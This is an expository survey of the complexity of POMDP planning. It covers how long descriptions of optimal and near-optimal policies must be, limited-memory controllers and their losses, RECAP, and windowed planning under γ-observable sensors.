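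The proof uses the POMDP built from a quantified formula, in which coins set the "for all" variables, the agent sets the "there is" variables, and the agent never has to pay if it has a winning strategy. Suppose that a fast program T could act optimally on every POMDP, given the right string. Then the formula would be true exactly when

there is a string d such that, for every sequence of coin flips, the choices that T computes from d make every clause hold.

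If the formula is true, an optimal policy never incurs a penalty, and there is a string d that makes T follow such a policy for this POMDP. If the formula is false, every strategy loses to some sequence of coin flips, so T does too, whatever d is.

The condition has the Σ₂ᵖ form. For a given d and sequence of flips, a computer can run T once for each of the agent's variables and then check the clauses, all in polynomial time. So every question in PSPACE would also be in Σ₂ᵖ, and the two classes would be equal.

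In the original game, the agent's moves alternate with coin flips. In the rewritten version, the agent writes down its whole strategy as d before any coins are flipped, and then all the flips happen at once. This rewriting works for any game if d may be exponentially long. The assumption that strategies have succinct descriptions keeps d short enough for Σ₂ᵖ.

### What the policy has to encode

In these POMDPs, a strategy consists of one function for each "there is" variable. The function gives the variable's value for every combination of the coin flips so far, so after 20 flips it has 1,048,576 possible inputs.

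Most functions of this size take about a million bits to specify, however they are described, because there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign "true" or "false" to the 1,048,576 inputs, and L bits can distinguish at most 2ᴸ of them.

But this counting argument doesn't apply to functions that come from short formulas. A formula with 40 variables and 100 clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables, takes about 1,900 bits to write down. Together with a rule for breaking ties, it completely determines an optimal policy. So only a tiny fraction of the possible functions can come from such formulas, and the formula itself is a short description of each one. However, nobody knows how to compute the function quickly from the formula.

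Factoring is an example. Suppose the coins set the 2,000 bits of a number N. The formula requires that, if N is greater than 1, the agent's variables give either two numbers greater than 1 whose product is N or a proof that N is prime. Every prime has a short proof of primality, and a polynomial number of clauses can check the multiplication or the proof step by step, so the formula is true and has polynomial length. A policy that never incurs a penalty must find factors of every composite number of up to 2,000 bits. A succinct description of that policy would amount to a fast factoring program, perhaps one that uses a precomputed string that works for all of these numbers.

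An agent that cannot factor can still do very well in this example. It can multiply any two numbers correctly and violate only the clause that requires the product to equal N. If there are a million clauses, its expected cost is one in a million. Corollary 1 concerns exactly optimal policies and leaves open whether nearly optimal ones always have succinct descriptions.

### Nearly optimal policies

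In 2022, Golowich and colleagues extended the result to ε-optimal policies and allowed longer strings, in an appendix to their paper on informative sensors. They say that ε-optimal policies have f-succinct descriptions if a single polynomial-time program T works for every POMDP with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. For each such POMDP of size at most n, there must be a string of at most f(n) symbols from which T can compute, for any history, the action of a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

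In their Theorem C.3, Golowich and colleagues take f(n) to be 2 to the power (log₂ n)ᶜ. For c = 1 this is n, and for c = 2 it is n raised to the power log₂ n, the earlier example of quasipolynomial growth. For c = 3 and n = 1,000,000, it is about 2⁷⁹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for exponential growth. They proved that if ε-optimal policies have descriptions of this length, for any fixed ε and c, then the exponential hierarchy collapses to its second level.

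The exponential hierarchy is like the polynomial hierarchy but with exponentially long strings. Its first level is NEXP, and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". If it collapsed to the second level, the later alternations would add no computational power. Most researchers think this collapse doesn't happen either.

The theorem covers a wide range of agents. T's input includes the string, so T can take quasipolynomial time for each action. The allowed error can be any fixed number, such as 5 points, because the horizon and the total reward can grow with n.

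The proof of the theorem starts with any question in PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues' result that approximation is hard lets a computer turn the question into a POMDP whose best value is at least some number p if the answer is "yes" and at most p − 3ε if it is "no". A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer is "yes" by sending a string that supposedly describes a good policy. The verifier simulates the POMDP many times, using T and the string to choose each action, and averages the total rewards. It accepts if the average is at least p − 2ε.

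If the answer is "yes", the prover can send the description of an ε-optimal policy, which has a value of at least p − ε. The average of enough simulated runs will probably be within ε of the policy's value, so the verifier accepts. If the answer is "no", T follows some policy whatever string the prover sends, and no policy has a value above p − 3ε. The average will probably be below p − 2ε, so the verifier rejects. It also rejects if T ever produces an invalid action.

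The verifier needs only a polynomial number of runs. If the total reward lies between 0 and q, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of N runs is below the expected total reward by ε or more is at most exp(−2Nε²/q²). The same bound applies to averages that are too high. Golowich and colleagues printed q instead of q² here, but correcting this changes only the number of runs needed, which remains polynomial.

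In the earlier example with 1,000 rounds, the total reward lies between 0 and 2,000, and the best value was at least 999 for "yes" and at most 21 for "no". If the prover's policy is within 100 points of the best, a verifier that accepts when the average total reward is 500 or more needs only 14 runs to be right with probability at least 2/3.

Calculating a policy's value exactly could be much harder than estimating it. In a related setting, Liberatore showed that deciding whether a given policy earns more than a given amount is as hard as deciding whether at least half of the possible true/false assignments to a formula's variables satisfy it. The verifier can use an estimate instead because the gap between "yes" and "no" cases is wide enough.

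This kind of exchange, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier makes random choices, is called a Merlin–Arthur proof. If ε-optimal policies had quasipolynomial-length descriptions, every question in PSPACE would have a Merlin–Arthur proof of quasipolynomial length. One such question is whether a formula is unsatisfiable, and nobody knows how to give a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. Pavan, Selman, Sengupta and Vinodchandran proved in 2007 that if unsatisfiability had interactive proofs like these, the exponential hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

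The theorem uses the exponential hierarchy because quasipolynomial strings are too long for the polynomial hierarchy. For an input of length 2ⁿ, a string of length 2 to the power (log₂ 2ⁿ)ᶜ has 2 to the power nᶜ symbols, which the exponential classes allow. If the descriptions had polynomial length, the same argument would give every question in PSPACE a Merlin–Arthur proof of polynomial length. Only questions in Σ₂ᵖ have such proofs, so PSPACE would again equal Σ₂ᵖ.

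### Which lengths the theorems rule out

Under their respective assumptions, the two theorems rule out polynomial-length descriptions of optimal policies and quasipolynomial-length descriptions of nearly optimal ones. They don't show that a description needs 2ⁿ symbols. For example, a length of 2 to the power √n grows faster than any quasipolynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. When n = 10,000, the two lengths are 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

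So Golowich and colleagues' remark about exponential space, quoted earlier, is correct for tables and trees, but their theorem doesn't establish it for programs. The introduction to Liberatore's article also mentions exponential space. The article's theorem is about visible states and shows only that the length is more than polynomial, again under an assumption.

Both results are also about the worst case. They imply that every fast program fails on some POMDPs, whatever strings it receives, but many POMDPs have optimal policies with very short descriptions. Golowich and colleagues' main result is that POMDPs with informative enough sensors have near-optimal policies with quasipolynomial-length descriptions.

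### One POMDP for all formulas

Corollary 1 uses a different POMDP for each formula, so a designer could tailor each string to one formula. But Liberatore's proof needs a single string that works for all formulas with a given number of variables.

Liberatore considered MDPs in which the agent sees the state but there are exponentially many states, so circuits rather than tables specify the transitions and rewards. A Boolean circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of inputs. In Liberatore's process, a random formula with n variables appears piece by piece. The agent then declares it satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and the process draws random values for the variables. Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random values satisfy the formula and 1 if they don't.

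With 10 variables, there are 1,024 possible sets of values. If at least one satisfies the formula, declaring "satisfiable" has a value of at least 1023/1024 + 2048/1024, or about 3. If none does, it has a value of 1. The optimal policy therefore gives the right answer for every formula, and a succinct description of it would provide a fast way to solve satisfiability for all formulas with 10 variables.

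P/poly is the class of decision problems that a fixed polynomial-time program can solve with the help of a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the length of the input. Equivalently, for each input length, a circuit with a polynomial number of gates solves the problem for all inputs of that length. Liberatore proved that if optimal policies always had succinct descriptions in this setting, P/poly would contain NP. By a 1980 theorem of Karp and Lipton, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

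The same idea works for POMDPs, even with only polynomially many states. Suppose a random quantified formula with m clauses appears one clause at a time. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables, so there are at most 8n³ possible clauses. The hidden state stores only one of the formula's clauses, at a position drawn in advance. The agent then chooses to play the usual game on this formula or to decline and take a small fixed penalty.

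If the formula is true, playing has an expected cost of zero. If it is false and has u "for all" variables, playing has an expected cost of at least 1/(m2ᵘ), as before. Setting the cost of declining at half that bound makes playing the best choice exactly when the formula is true. The optimal policy for this one POMDP therefore decides the truth of every formula of the given size. If these policies had succinct descriptions for every size, P/poly would contain PSPACE.

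The converse is also true. A computer needs only polynomial memory to find an optimal action after any given history. So if P/poly contained PSPACE, there would be a polynomial-size circuit for each input length that takes a POMDP and a history and outputs an optimal action. The circuit and the POMDP together would be a succinct description of an optimal policy. Optimal policies for all POMDPs therefore have succinct descriptions exactly when P/poly contains PSPACE.

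Under the stronger assumption that deciding the truth of quantified formulas of length n takes circuits of size at least 2^(n^(1/k)) for some fixed k, the same construction shows that some optimal policies need descriptions whose length is also exponential in a fixed root of the problem's size.

### Why there is no unconditional proof

Proving unconditionally that some optimal policies have no succinct description would require proving that PSPACE contains a problem with no polynomial-size circuits. Every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits, so this would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which has been an open question for decades.

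The two assumptions behind the theorems are that PSPACE doesn't equal Σ₂ᵖ and that the exponential hierarchy doesn't collapse. Proving either one is at least as hard as proving that P/poly doesn't contain PSPACE. If P/poly did contain PSPACE, succinct descriptions would always exist, so by the theorems both assumptions would be false.

Nobody had done this by early December 2026, although AI systems had solved several other famous problems in complexity theory that autumn. Known results on Boolean circuits suggest that such a proof may be far off. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported the first proof that a non-trivial problem needs more than a linear number of gates. The problem is to decide whether all the items in a list are different, and the bound is n times a power of log n. An internal OpenAI model proved the bound as a step in a paper on matrix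 multiplication, where Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of the step that links the paper's result to Boolean circuits. A proof that P/poly doesn't contain PSPACE would need a lower bound that exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

Much higher lower bounds are known for larger classes. In *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, Ren and Williams (2026) proved a bound of 2ⁿ/n gates, close to the highest possible, for a class that allows exponential time, answers to Merlin–Arthur questions and one bit of advice. Nobody knows how to prove a similar bound for a class as small as PSPACE.

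In *From Gödel incompleteness to the consistency of circuit lower bounds*, Atserias and Müller (2026) proved the more modest result that a certain weak theory of arithmetic cannot refute the claim that some question in EXP has no polynomial-size circuits. To get the same result for PSPACE, they would need to show that two particular theories differ, and as of April 2026 nobody had done so.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that for algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply numbers, the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any polynomial in n. The permanent is defined much like the determinant but without minus signs. The result doesn't show that PSPACE lacks polynomial-size Boolean circuits,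 because a Boolean circuit can manipulate the individual digits of numbers and might need fewer operations.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't affect the theorems on description length either. A quasipolynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would collapse the exponential hierarchy and so undermine Theorem C.3, but the new algorithms are much slower. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to a power proportional to n log log n/√(log n), whereas in a quasipolynomial the exponent is only a power of log n.

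In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a Computational Complexity blog post of 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson was less sure about the timing and put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not settle the question about policies. It would show that no polynomial-time program can decide every quantified formula on its own, but a program given a precomputed string for each input length might still do so. A proof that some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits would settle it, because PSPACE contains NP.

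## What does it cost to act with limited memory?

An agent with too little memory for the optimal policy has to use another policy. Depending on the problem, the agent may lose none of the optimal policy's value or nearly all of it.

### No memory at all

A memoryless policy chooses each action using only the latest observation. Suppose an agent sees a red or a blue light, with equal probability, then walks down a featureless corridor to a junction. If the light was red, turning left earns M points and turning right loses M. If it was blue, the rewards are reversed. An agent that remembers the colour can always earn M. A memoryless agent sees the same junction in both cases, so it averages 0 whatever it does. It therefore earns M points less on average, and this gap can be arbitrarily large.

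The loss is also arbitrarily large in a maze that Littman published in 1994. Cohen and Parmentier (2022) write in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* that examples like this led most researchers to dismiss memoryless policies. To test whether such losses are common, they computed the best memoryless policy for 28 small problems from a standard library, over a horizon of 20 steps. These policies could also depend on the time, but the agent had no record of what it had seen.

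They wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a 0-or-1 variable records whether the agent takes a given action after a given observation at a given step. The solver found the best policy for 24 of the problems within an hour and came within 1% of the optimum on the other four. The tiger problem took 16 minutes, even though it has only two states.

Cohen and Parmentier report in their introduction that 60% of problems were within 20% of the optimum. The figures in their results table are slightly better, with 20 of the 28 problems (71%) within 20% and 14 within 10%.

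The gap is measured from an upper bound on the optimal value, because the optimum itself could not be computed. The bound comes from letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values and adding constraints that exclude some impossible solutions. Without those constraints, the bound would equal the value for an agent that sees the state. Where the memoryless policy has a positive value, the true gap is no larger than the reported one.

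The tiger problem had the largest gap of the 28, at 122%. A gap above 100% means that the best memoryless policy loses points on average. An agent that only listens loses 1 point per step, while the optimal rule earns about 1.1 points per step in the long run.

Cohen and Parmentier also used memoryless policies to help an agent that keeps a belief. At each step, the agent uses its current belief to choose an action as if all its later choices would be memoryless. On most of the problems, this method did about as well as SARSOP, a leading approximate planner.

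### Why choosing at random can help

Randomising can help a memoryless agent a lot, though it doesn't help an agent with full memory. Suppose the agent starts in one of two identical-looking rooms, each with probability 1/2. Both rooms have the same two buttons, but only button 1 opens the first room and only button 2 opens the second. The agent loses 1 point for each step it spends in a room, and the discount factor is 0.95.

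| Policy | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|
| Always press the same button | 10.5 |
| Choose a button by a coin flip at each step | 1.9 |
| Alternate between the buttons | 1.5 |

A deterministic memoryless agent presses the same button forever, so half the time it never gets out. An agent that chooses by coin flip eventually tries the other button. Alternating between the buttons is better still, but it requires one bit of memory or a clock.

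With a clock and a finite horizon, the agent no longer needs to randomise. If its choices are fixed everywhere except after one observation at one step, its expected total reward is a weighted average over the actions it might take there, so some single action does at least as well as choosing randomly. The agent can replace every random choice this way, one at a time. Without a clock, the same action probabilities apply at many steps, so the expected reward is no longer a simple average.

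### Finite-state controllers

In a basic finite-state controller, each memory state m specifies an action a(m) and, for each observation o, the next memory state u(m, o).

A planner can calculate a controller's value exactly. Let V(m, s) be the expected discounted reward when the agent is in memory state m and the world is in state s. Then

V(m, s) = R(s, a(m)) + β Σₛ′ T(s, a(m), s′) Σₒ Z(s′, a(m), o) V(u(m, o), s′).

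There is one such equation for each pair of a memory state and a world state, and all of them are linear. For the five-value counter in the tiger problem, there are ten equations, with this solution at β = 0.95:

| Memory state | Action | Value, tiger on left | Value, tiger on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" ahead by two | Open right | 28.4 | −81.6 |
| "Left" ahead by one | Listen | 24.7 | 3.0 |
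| Level | Listen | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| "Right" ahead by one | Listen | 3.0 | 24.7 |
| "Right" ahead by two | Open left | −81.6 | 28.4 |

Each row is an α-vector. Weighting the second row's entries by 0.85 and 0.15 and adding them gives 21.4, the same value that Bellman's equation gave for a lead of one.

The planner can also use these values to improve the controller. In Hansen's policy iteration method, which Poupart describes, the planner applies one backup to the controller's α-vectors and adds a memory state for each new vector that survives pruning. If a new memory state is at least as good as an old one in every world state, the planner deletes the old one and redirects its incoming arrows to the new one. The value of each belief never falls, and the values converge to the optimum. But if the controller has N memory states, one round can add as many as A × Nᴼ new ones, so the controller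 may grow exponentially.

Poupart's bounded policy iteration keeps the number of memory states fixed. It takes one memory state at a time and looks for a random mixture of actions and next memory states that would raise that memory state's value by the same amount δ in every world state. A linear program finds the largest possible δ.

The randomness lets the agent do without some memory states. In the earlier example of three tiger plans, the third was never the only best plan, yet neither of the others was better than it in both states. A coin flip between the other two has the same value as the third in each state, so a controller that can flip coins doesn't need the third.

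The linear program has separate probabilities for each observation, so with 4 actions, 10 observations and 30 memory states it needs only about 1,200 variables. Giving each combination of an action and next memory states its own variable would take 2.4 × 10¹⁵.

Bounded policy iteration can get stuck at a controller that is not the best of its size. This happens when each memory state's α-vector already touches the backed-up value function at some belief, because the planner then cannot raise the vector everywhere at once. Poupart's remedy is to add one or a few memory states each time.

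Methods that make small local improvements can fail badly when only a long sequence of actions brings a benefit. Poupart gives the example of a system that asks a user questions to learn their preferences. Each question carries a penalty, and the answers are worth little until the system has several of them. A planner that adjusts the policy slightly at each stage may therefore produce a policy that asks nothing.

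### How hard is it to find the best small policy?

Limiting memory usually makes planning easier in theory, but it is still hard. For each kind of policy, the table shows the complexity of deciding whether one exists with at least a given value. "Small" means the number of memory states is at most polynomial in the problem size.

| Kind of policy | Horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | Infinite, discounted | NP-complete |
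| Small deterministic controller | Infinite, discounted | NP-complete |
| Small controller with a clock, random or not | Finite | NP-complete |
| Small randomised controller | Infinite, discounted | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Any policy with a short description | Finite | NP^PP-complete |
| Any policy | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Any policy | Infinite, discounted | Undecidable |

*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) is the source for the infinite-horizon results on memoryless policies and small controllers, and it summarises earlier work on the deterministic cases. A small deterministic controller has a short description, and a computer can check its value by solving linear equations, so the deterministic problem is in NP.

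Finding the best controller with limited memory is still hard because there are many controllers and their parts interact. The tiger problem has about 2.4 billion deterministic controllers with five memory states. Changing the action in one memory state changes which world states the agent is likely to be in when it reaches the others, so the planner cannot choose the actions separately. Vlassis and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even if the agent sees the world state. In that case, a controller with one memory state per world state would be easy to find, but a smaller one has to use the same memory state for several world states.

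Bovy and colleagues proved that finding the best small controller with a clock is NP-complete for a finite horizon. They treat the controller as a memoryless policy in a larger POMDP whose state also includes the agent's memory. Some deterministic policy is optimal there, by the argument about replacing coin flips, and a computer can check that policy quickly.

A controller without a clock sometimes needs to randomise, which makes the complexity harder to determine. Vlassis and colleagues proved hardness for the simplest case, a "blind" controller that ignores observations and draws every action from one fixed distribution. In their construction, the agent moves to a location of its choice on a map at each step. It is penalised if the new location is the same as the previous one or next to it.

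An agent that always picks the same location is penalized at every step. The best strategy is to find the largest set of locations in which no two are neighbours, and pick each with equal probability. If the set has k locations, the agent is penalized on average on 1/k of its moves after the first. Finding such a set is NP-hard.

It is also unclear whether the problem for randomised controllers is in NP, because the best probabilities may be irrational. In the two-room example, suppose a step costs 1 in the first room and 4 in the second. A formula from Vlassis and colleagues gives the best probabilities as 6/19 for button 1 and 13/19 for button 2. If the costs are 1 and 2 instead, the best probabilities involve √2.

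With many rooms, checking whether the agent can achieve a given cost means checking whether a sum of square roots exceeds a whole number. When the two are extremely close, a computer may need very many digits to tell them apart. In 2012, nobody had shown that this comparison is in NP, and the complexity of approximating the best randomised controller was also open. *Open Problem* (Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar, 2016) still listed finding an exact or approximate method for randomised memoryless policies as unsolved.

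A policy with a short description can still have many memory states, like the program that repeats 20 random bits. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* covers finite-horizon policies with small representations. For these, even calculating the expected reward of a given policy is PP-complete. PP is the class of questions that amount to asking whether at least half of all possible strings pass a quick check, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. A short program can respond differently to exponentially many histories, so a system of linear equations with one unknown per memory state can be too large to solve efficiently.

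Finding the best policy of this kind is NP^PP-complete. This means a computer could check a proposed policy in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in PP. PSPACE contains NP^PP, so the problem is no harder than unrestricted planning, and most researchers believe it is easier.

More memory can make the search for a policy easier. Bovy and colleagues considered an agent with a clock but no observations that must get the best worst-case result over n possible models. The best policy mixes at most n lists of actions, so an agent with at least n memory states can pick a list at random at the start and remember it. The problem is then NP-complete. With memory for only half as many lists, for example, the agent has to make new random choices along the way. The problem then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution,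 which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

### A lower bound on the loss

In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) proved a limit on how well any controller of a given size can perform. Most other research on controllers is about how to build good ones.

In their model, a B-bit controller has at most 2ᴮ memory states. The agent chooses its action from its memory and the current observation, then updates its memory. It may randomise, and its rules may change over time. Since the current observation doesn't use memory, a 0-bit controller is a memoryless policy with a clock. Two bits are enough for the tiger problem because the agent needs only four memory states, one for each possible lead before the current report (−1, 0 or +1) and one for having just opened a door.

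The lower bound relies on a set of regions of the belief space, labelled 1 to N, which Kutay and colleagues call a decision witness. For any current observation, each label has one best action, no two labels have the same best action, and every other action is worse by at least some margin η. Beliefs outside these regions don't count towards the bound.

To avoid the loss, the agent has to work out the current label from its memory and the current observation. This turns a control problem into a guessing problem, and information theory limits how often a guess based on B bits can be right. For any B-bit controller, the loss in expected discounted reward is at least

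βᵗ × η × Pr(E) × (H − I − 1)/log₂ N

at step t, or zero if this is negative. Apart from the discount βᵗ, it has three factors:

- η is the cost of a wrong action.
- Pr(E) is the probability that the agent's true belief is in one of the labelled regions at step t, with an observation that the witness covers.
- The fraction measures the remaining uncertainty. H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, once the agent has seen the current observation, and I is the most that any B-bit summary of the history can reduce it.

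If the current observation identifies the label, H is zero and so is the bound. The bounds for different steps can be added because a controller's total loss is the discounted sum of its loss at each step relative to the best action for the true belief.

The "−1" in the fraction makes the bound weak for small problems. With only two labels, H is at most 1 bit, so the bound is always zero. Kutay and colleagues also worked out a bound for an agent that must identify which of K hidden sources is producing noisy signals. That bound is positive only if K is more than four times the number of memory states.

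### Tracking a position with too few bits

Counting gives a much sharper result in another of their examples. An object moves around a circle of K positions, taking a random step of limited size each time. The agent earns 1 point per step for naming the object's exact position. With probability q, a beacon reports the position. Otherwise, the agent learns only how far the object has just moved. The first reading always comes from the beacon.

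An agent with enough memory adds each movement to the last known position and is always right. At a discount factor of 0.95, it earns a total of 20 points.

Now suppose the agent has only B bits. When the beacon reports, it is still right. When it learns only the latest movement, its answer depends on that movement and its memory. For a given movement it can therefore give at most 2ᴮ different answers, while all K positions are equally likely. It is right with probability at most 2ᴮ/K. Adding up the losses from every step after the first gives a total of at least

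β(1 − q)/(1 − β) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K), as long as 2ᴮ is at most K.

Kutay and colleagues showed that an agent can achieve exactly this loss if 2ᴮ divides K. For 64 positions and 4 bits, the agent stores the remainder of the position divided by 16. When the object moves, the agent adds the movement to the remainder, which keeps it correct. It then guesses one of the four positions with that remainder and is right a quarter of the time. Storing the rough zone the object is in would work less well, because after a few small movements the agent couldn't tell whether the object had crossed into the next zone.

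With q = 0.1 and 64 positions, the losses are:

| Bits of memory | Chance of being right without the beacon | Loss out of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 16.8 |
| 1 | 3.1% | 16.6 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 16.0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 25% | 12.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 8.6 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 |

The first bit of memory adds less than 0.3 points and the sixth adds more than 8, because each extra bit doubles the chance of being right. This pattern depends on the reward giving no credit for a near miss.

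The general formula would give a lower bound of only about 2.9 points for 4 bits and zero for 5, so Kutay and colleagues used the counting argument instead. The result is exact only if the sensor never fails. If some readings are lost, a controller no longer matches the formula they prove for the minimum loss, although the gap disappears as failures become rarer.

### What to keep in memory

With the same number of bits of memory, a running summary can do better than a record of recent observations. In another example from Kutay and colleagues, a hidden bit stays fixed for at most 2ᴮ − 1 steps and is then redrawn. At each step, the agent receives one noisy report of the bit and sees how long ago it was redrawn. The agent earns a point for each correct guess.

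The order of the reports doesn't matter, so the agent can guess optimally just by counting the 1s it has received since the last redraw. The count has at most 2ᴮ possible values, so it fits in B bits. The same B bits could store only the last B reports.

For 3 bits, compare the following two sequences of reports, each covering seven steps since the last redraw:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1

1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1

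An agent with a window sees only the current report and the previous three, and these four reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 in both cases. But the totals are one and four, and the best guess is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. So any window policy must do worse than the counter, though the proof doesn't show by how much.

Kutay and colleagues also developed RECAP, a method for choosing what a controller should remember. Each memory state stands for one belief on a list of typical beliefs, which RECAP selects from those that occur in simulated runs. When an observation arrives, the agent updates its current belief by Bayes' rule, chooses an action, predicts the next belief and rounds it to the nearest one on the list. RECAP favours lists that represent the simulated beliefs closely, remain accurate after further updates, and rarely lead the agent to choose a worse action.

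With 2 to 4 bits of memory, RECAP came first or tied for first on nine of 11 standard problems when compared with six other ways of using the same number of bits. It came second on the other two, "network" and "1d noisy". The table compares RECAP's average discounted reward with that of a window and of a planner that keeps the full belief.

| Problem | Bits | Window | RECAP | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
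| Paint | 2 | 0.41 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Marking | 2 | 2.56 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| Saci | 2 | −4.22 | 14.65 | 14.65 |
| Line4 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Shuttle | 3 | 0.00 | 32.94 | 32.94 |
| Network | 3 | −108.57 | 272.62 | 290.10 |
| 1d noisy | 3 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Query | 3 | 247.24 | 355.80 | 356.43 |
| Mini-hall | 4 | 0.19 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 4x4 | 4 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 2.08 |

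On five problems, acting with a list of 4 to 16 beliefs earned as much reward as acting with the full belief. On the 4x5x2 problem, RECAP earned far more than the other limited-memory methods, but less than a third of the reward earned with the full belief.

The poor results for windows may be due more to how the experimenters turned them into policies than to windows themselves. When Cohen and Parmentier searched directly for the best memoryless policy with a clock, the one they found came within 0.1% of the upper bound on Saci and Query, and within 8% on Shuttle. Their horizon was only 20 steps, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a better policy could make much better use of recent observations.

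Kutay and colleagues also proved an upper bound on RECAP's loss, but it doesn't apply to the settings they tested, so the evidence that RECAP works well comes from their experiments. RECAP mixes each stored belief with a fixed distribution to keep Bayes' rule from magnifying errors. The proof requires this distribution to have a weight of more than 65% at a discount factor of 0.95, but the experiments used a weight of 2%.

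### Infinite horizons

Poupart notes that some POMDPs have optimal infinite-horizon policies that need infinitely many memory states, so a finite controller may not be exactly optimal. With discounting, though, a finite controller can come within any chosen ε of the optimum, because it can follow an optimal policy tree until the remaining rewards hardly matter and then take any action.

A planner can calculate in advance how large a policy is sufficient, but that size may be far larger than necessary. In the tiger problem, the tree that guarantees a policy within 1 point of the best has 149 steps and about 7 × 10⁴⁴ nodes, while the optimal counter has five memory states.

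Without discounting, no formula can give a sufficient controller size for every POMDP. If there were one, a planner could compute the size, evaluate every deterministic controller with that many memory states and keep the best, which would be within ε of the optimum. But Madani, Hanks and Condon's result shows that no algorithm can do this for some classes of undiscounted problems.

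## When is a short or compact memory provably enough?

Suppose two observers start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then see the same actions and observations. If their beliefs soon agree, their starting beliefs no longer matter, and an agent can discard old data with little loss in performance. Researchers call this convergence filter stability, where a filter is the rule for updating a belief.

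In the tiger problem, this can happen through the sensor or the dynamics. Suppose one observer starts 90% sure that the tiger is on the left, and another starts 90% sure that it is on the right. If the agent listens ten times and hears the tiger on the left eight times, both observers end up more than 99.9% sure that it is on the left. If the agent opens a door instead, the tiger moves at random and both beliefs immediately become 50%.

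Kara and Yüksel showed that a policy using only a short window of recent data can be nearly optimal if the transitions mix, meaning that they quickly blur the differences between starting states. Golowich and colleagues object that such a condition has to hold for every action. One version of it fails if any action leads from two different states to sets of next states that don't overlap. Listening for the tiger is such an action, since the tiger stays where it is.

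Dobson and colleagues summarise two other approaches that limit the beliefs an agent can have. In 1996, Burago and colleagues considered deterministic sensors for which each observation can come from only a few states. In 2007, Hsu, Lee and Rong assumed that a small set of beliefs comes close to every belief the agent can reach. The earlier example with blank readings violates that assumption, although its sensor reveals the state half the time.

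### Sensors that tell beliefs apart

The condition that Golowich and colleagues use restricts only the sensor. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had introduced it in 2007 to study how errors in a belief fade. A sensor is γ-observable if, for every two beliefs b and b′,

Σₒ |Pr(o | b) − Pr(o | b′)| ≥ γ Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|.

If two observers disagree about the state, their predictions of the sensor's reading must therefore differ by at least γ times as much. A sensor that reveals the state with probability γ and otherwise gives a blank reading meets this condition exactly. So does one that reports the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. For an agent that listens for the tiger, γ is 0.7, the difference between the probabilities of hearing it behind the correct door (0.85) and the wrong one (0.15).

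This condition is attractive because it allows any dynamics. An engineer often can't change how a system behaves, but may be able to add a better sensor. In the hungry baby example, Dobson and colleagues point out that a parent can't alter how hunger develops but can measure how much milk the baby drinks.

The condition is still demanding. If two states always look the same, γ is zero, because an agent certain of one would expect the same observations as an agent certain of the other. γ is also zero whenever there are fewer observations than states, because at least two different beliefs must then predict the same observations. The condition therefore fails for the laser tag problem, which has 870 states and 30 observations.

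### Planning with a window

Golowich and colleagues proved that for a γ-observable POMDP with S states, A actions, O observations and horizon H, a planner can find an ε-optimal policy in time

H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the observation. The exponent is the length of the window, in steps. It grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, so for fixed γ the time is quasipolynomial. With 100 states and ε = 1, lengthening the horizon from 100 steps to 10,000 raises log(SH/ε) from 9.2 to 13.8.

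The algorithm has three parts:

1. Fix a window length L, and list every possible sequence of L actions and observations.
2. For each window, compute the belief of an agent that considered every state equally likely just before the window began and then updated by Bayes' rule. During the first L steps, use the true starting distribution, because the window still holds the whole history.
3. Work backwards from the last step. For each window w, choose the action that maximises the expected reward plus the value of the next window, which is w with the newest action and observation added and the oldest dropped.

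The third part is Bellman's recursion with windows in place of histories. It produces a table of at most (OA)ᴸ actions for each step.

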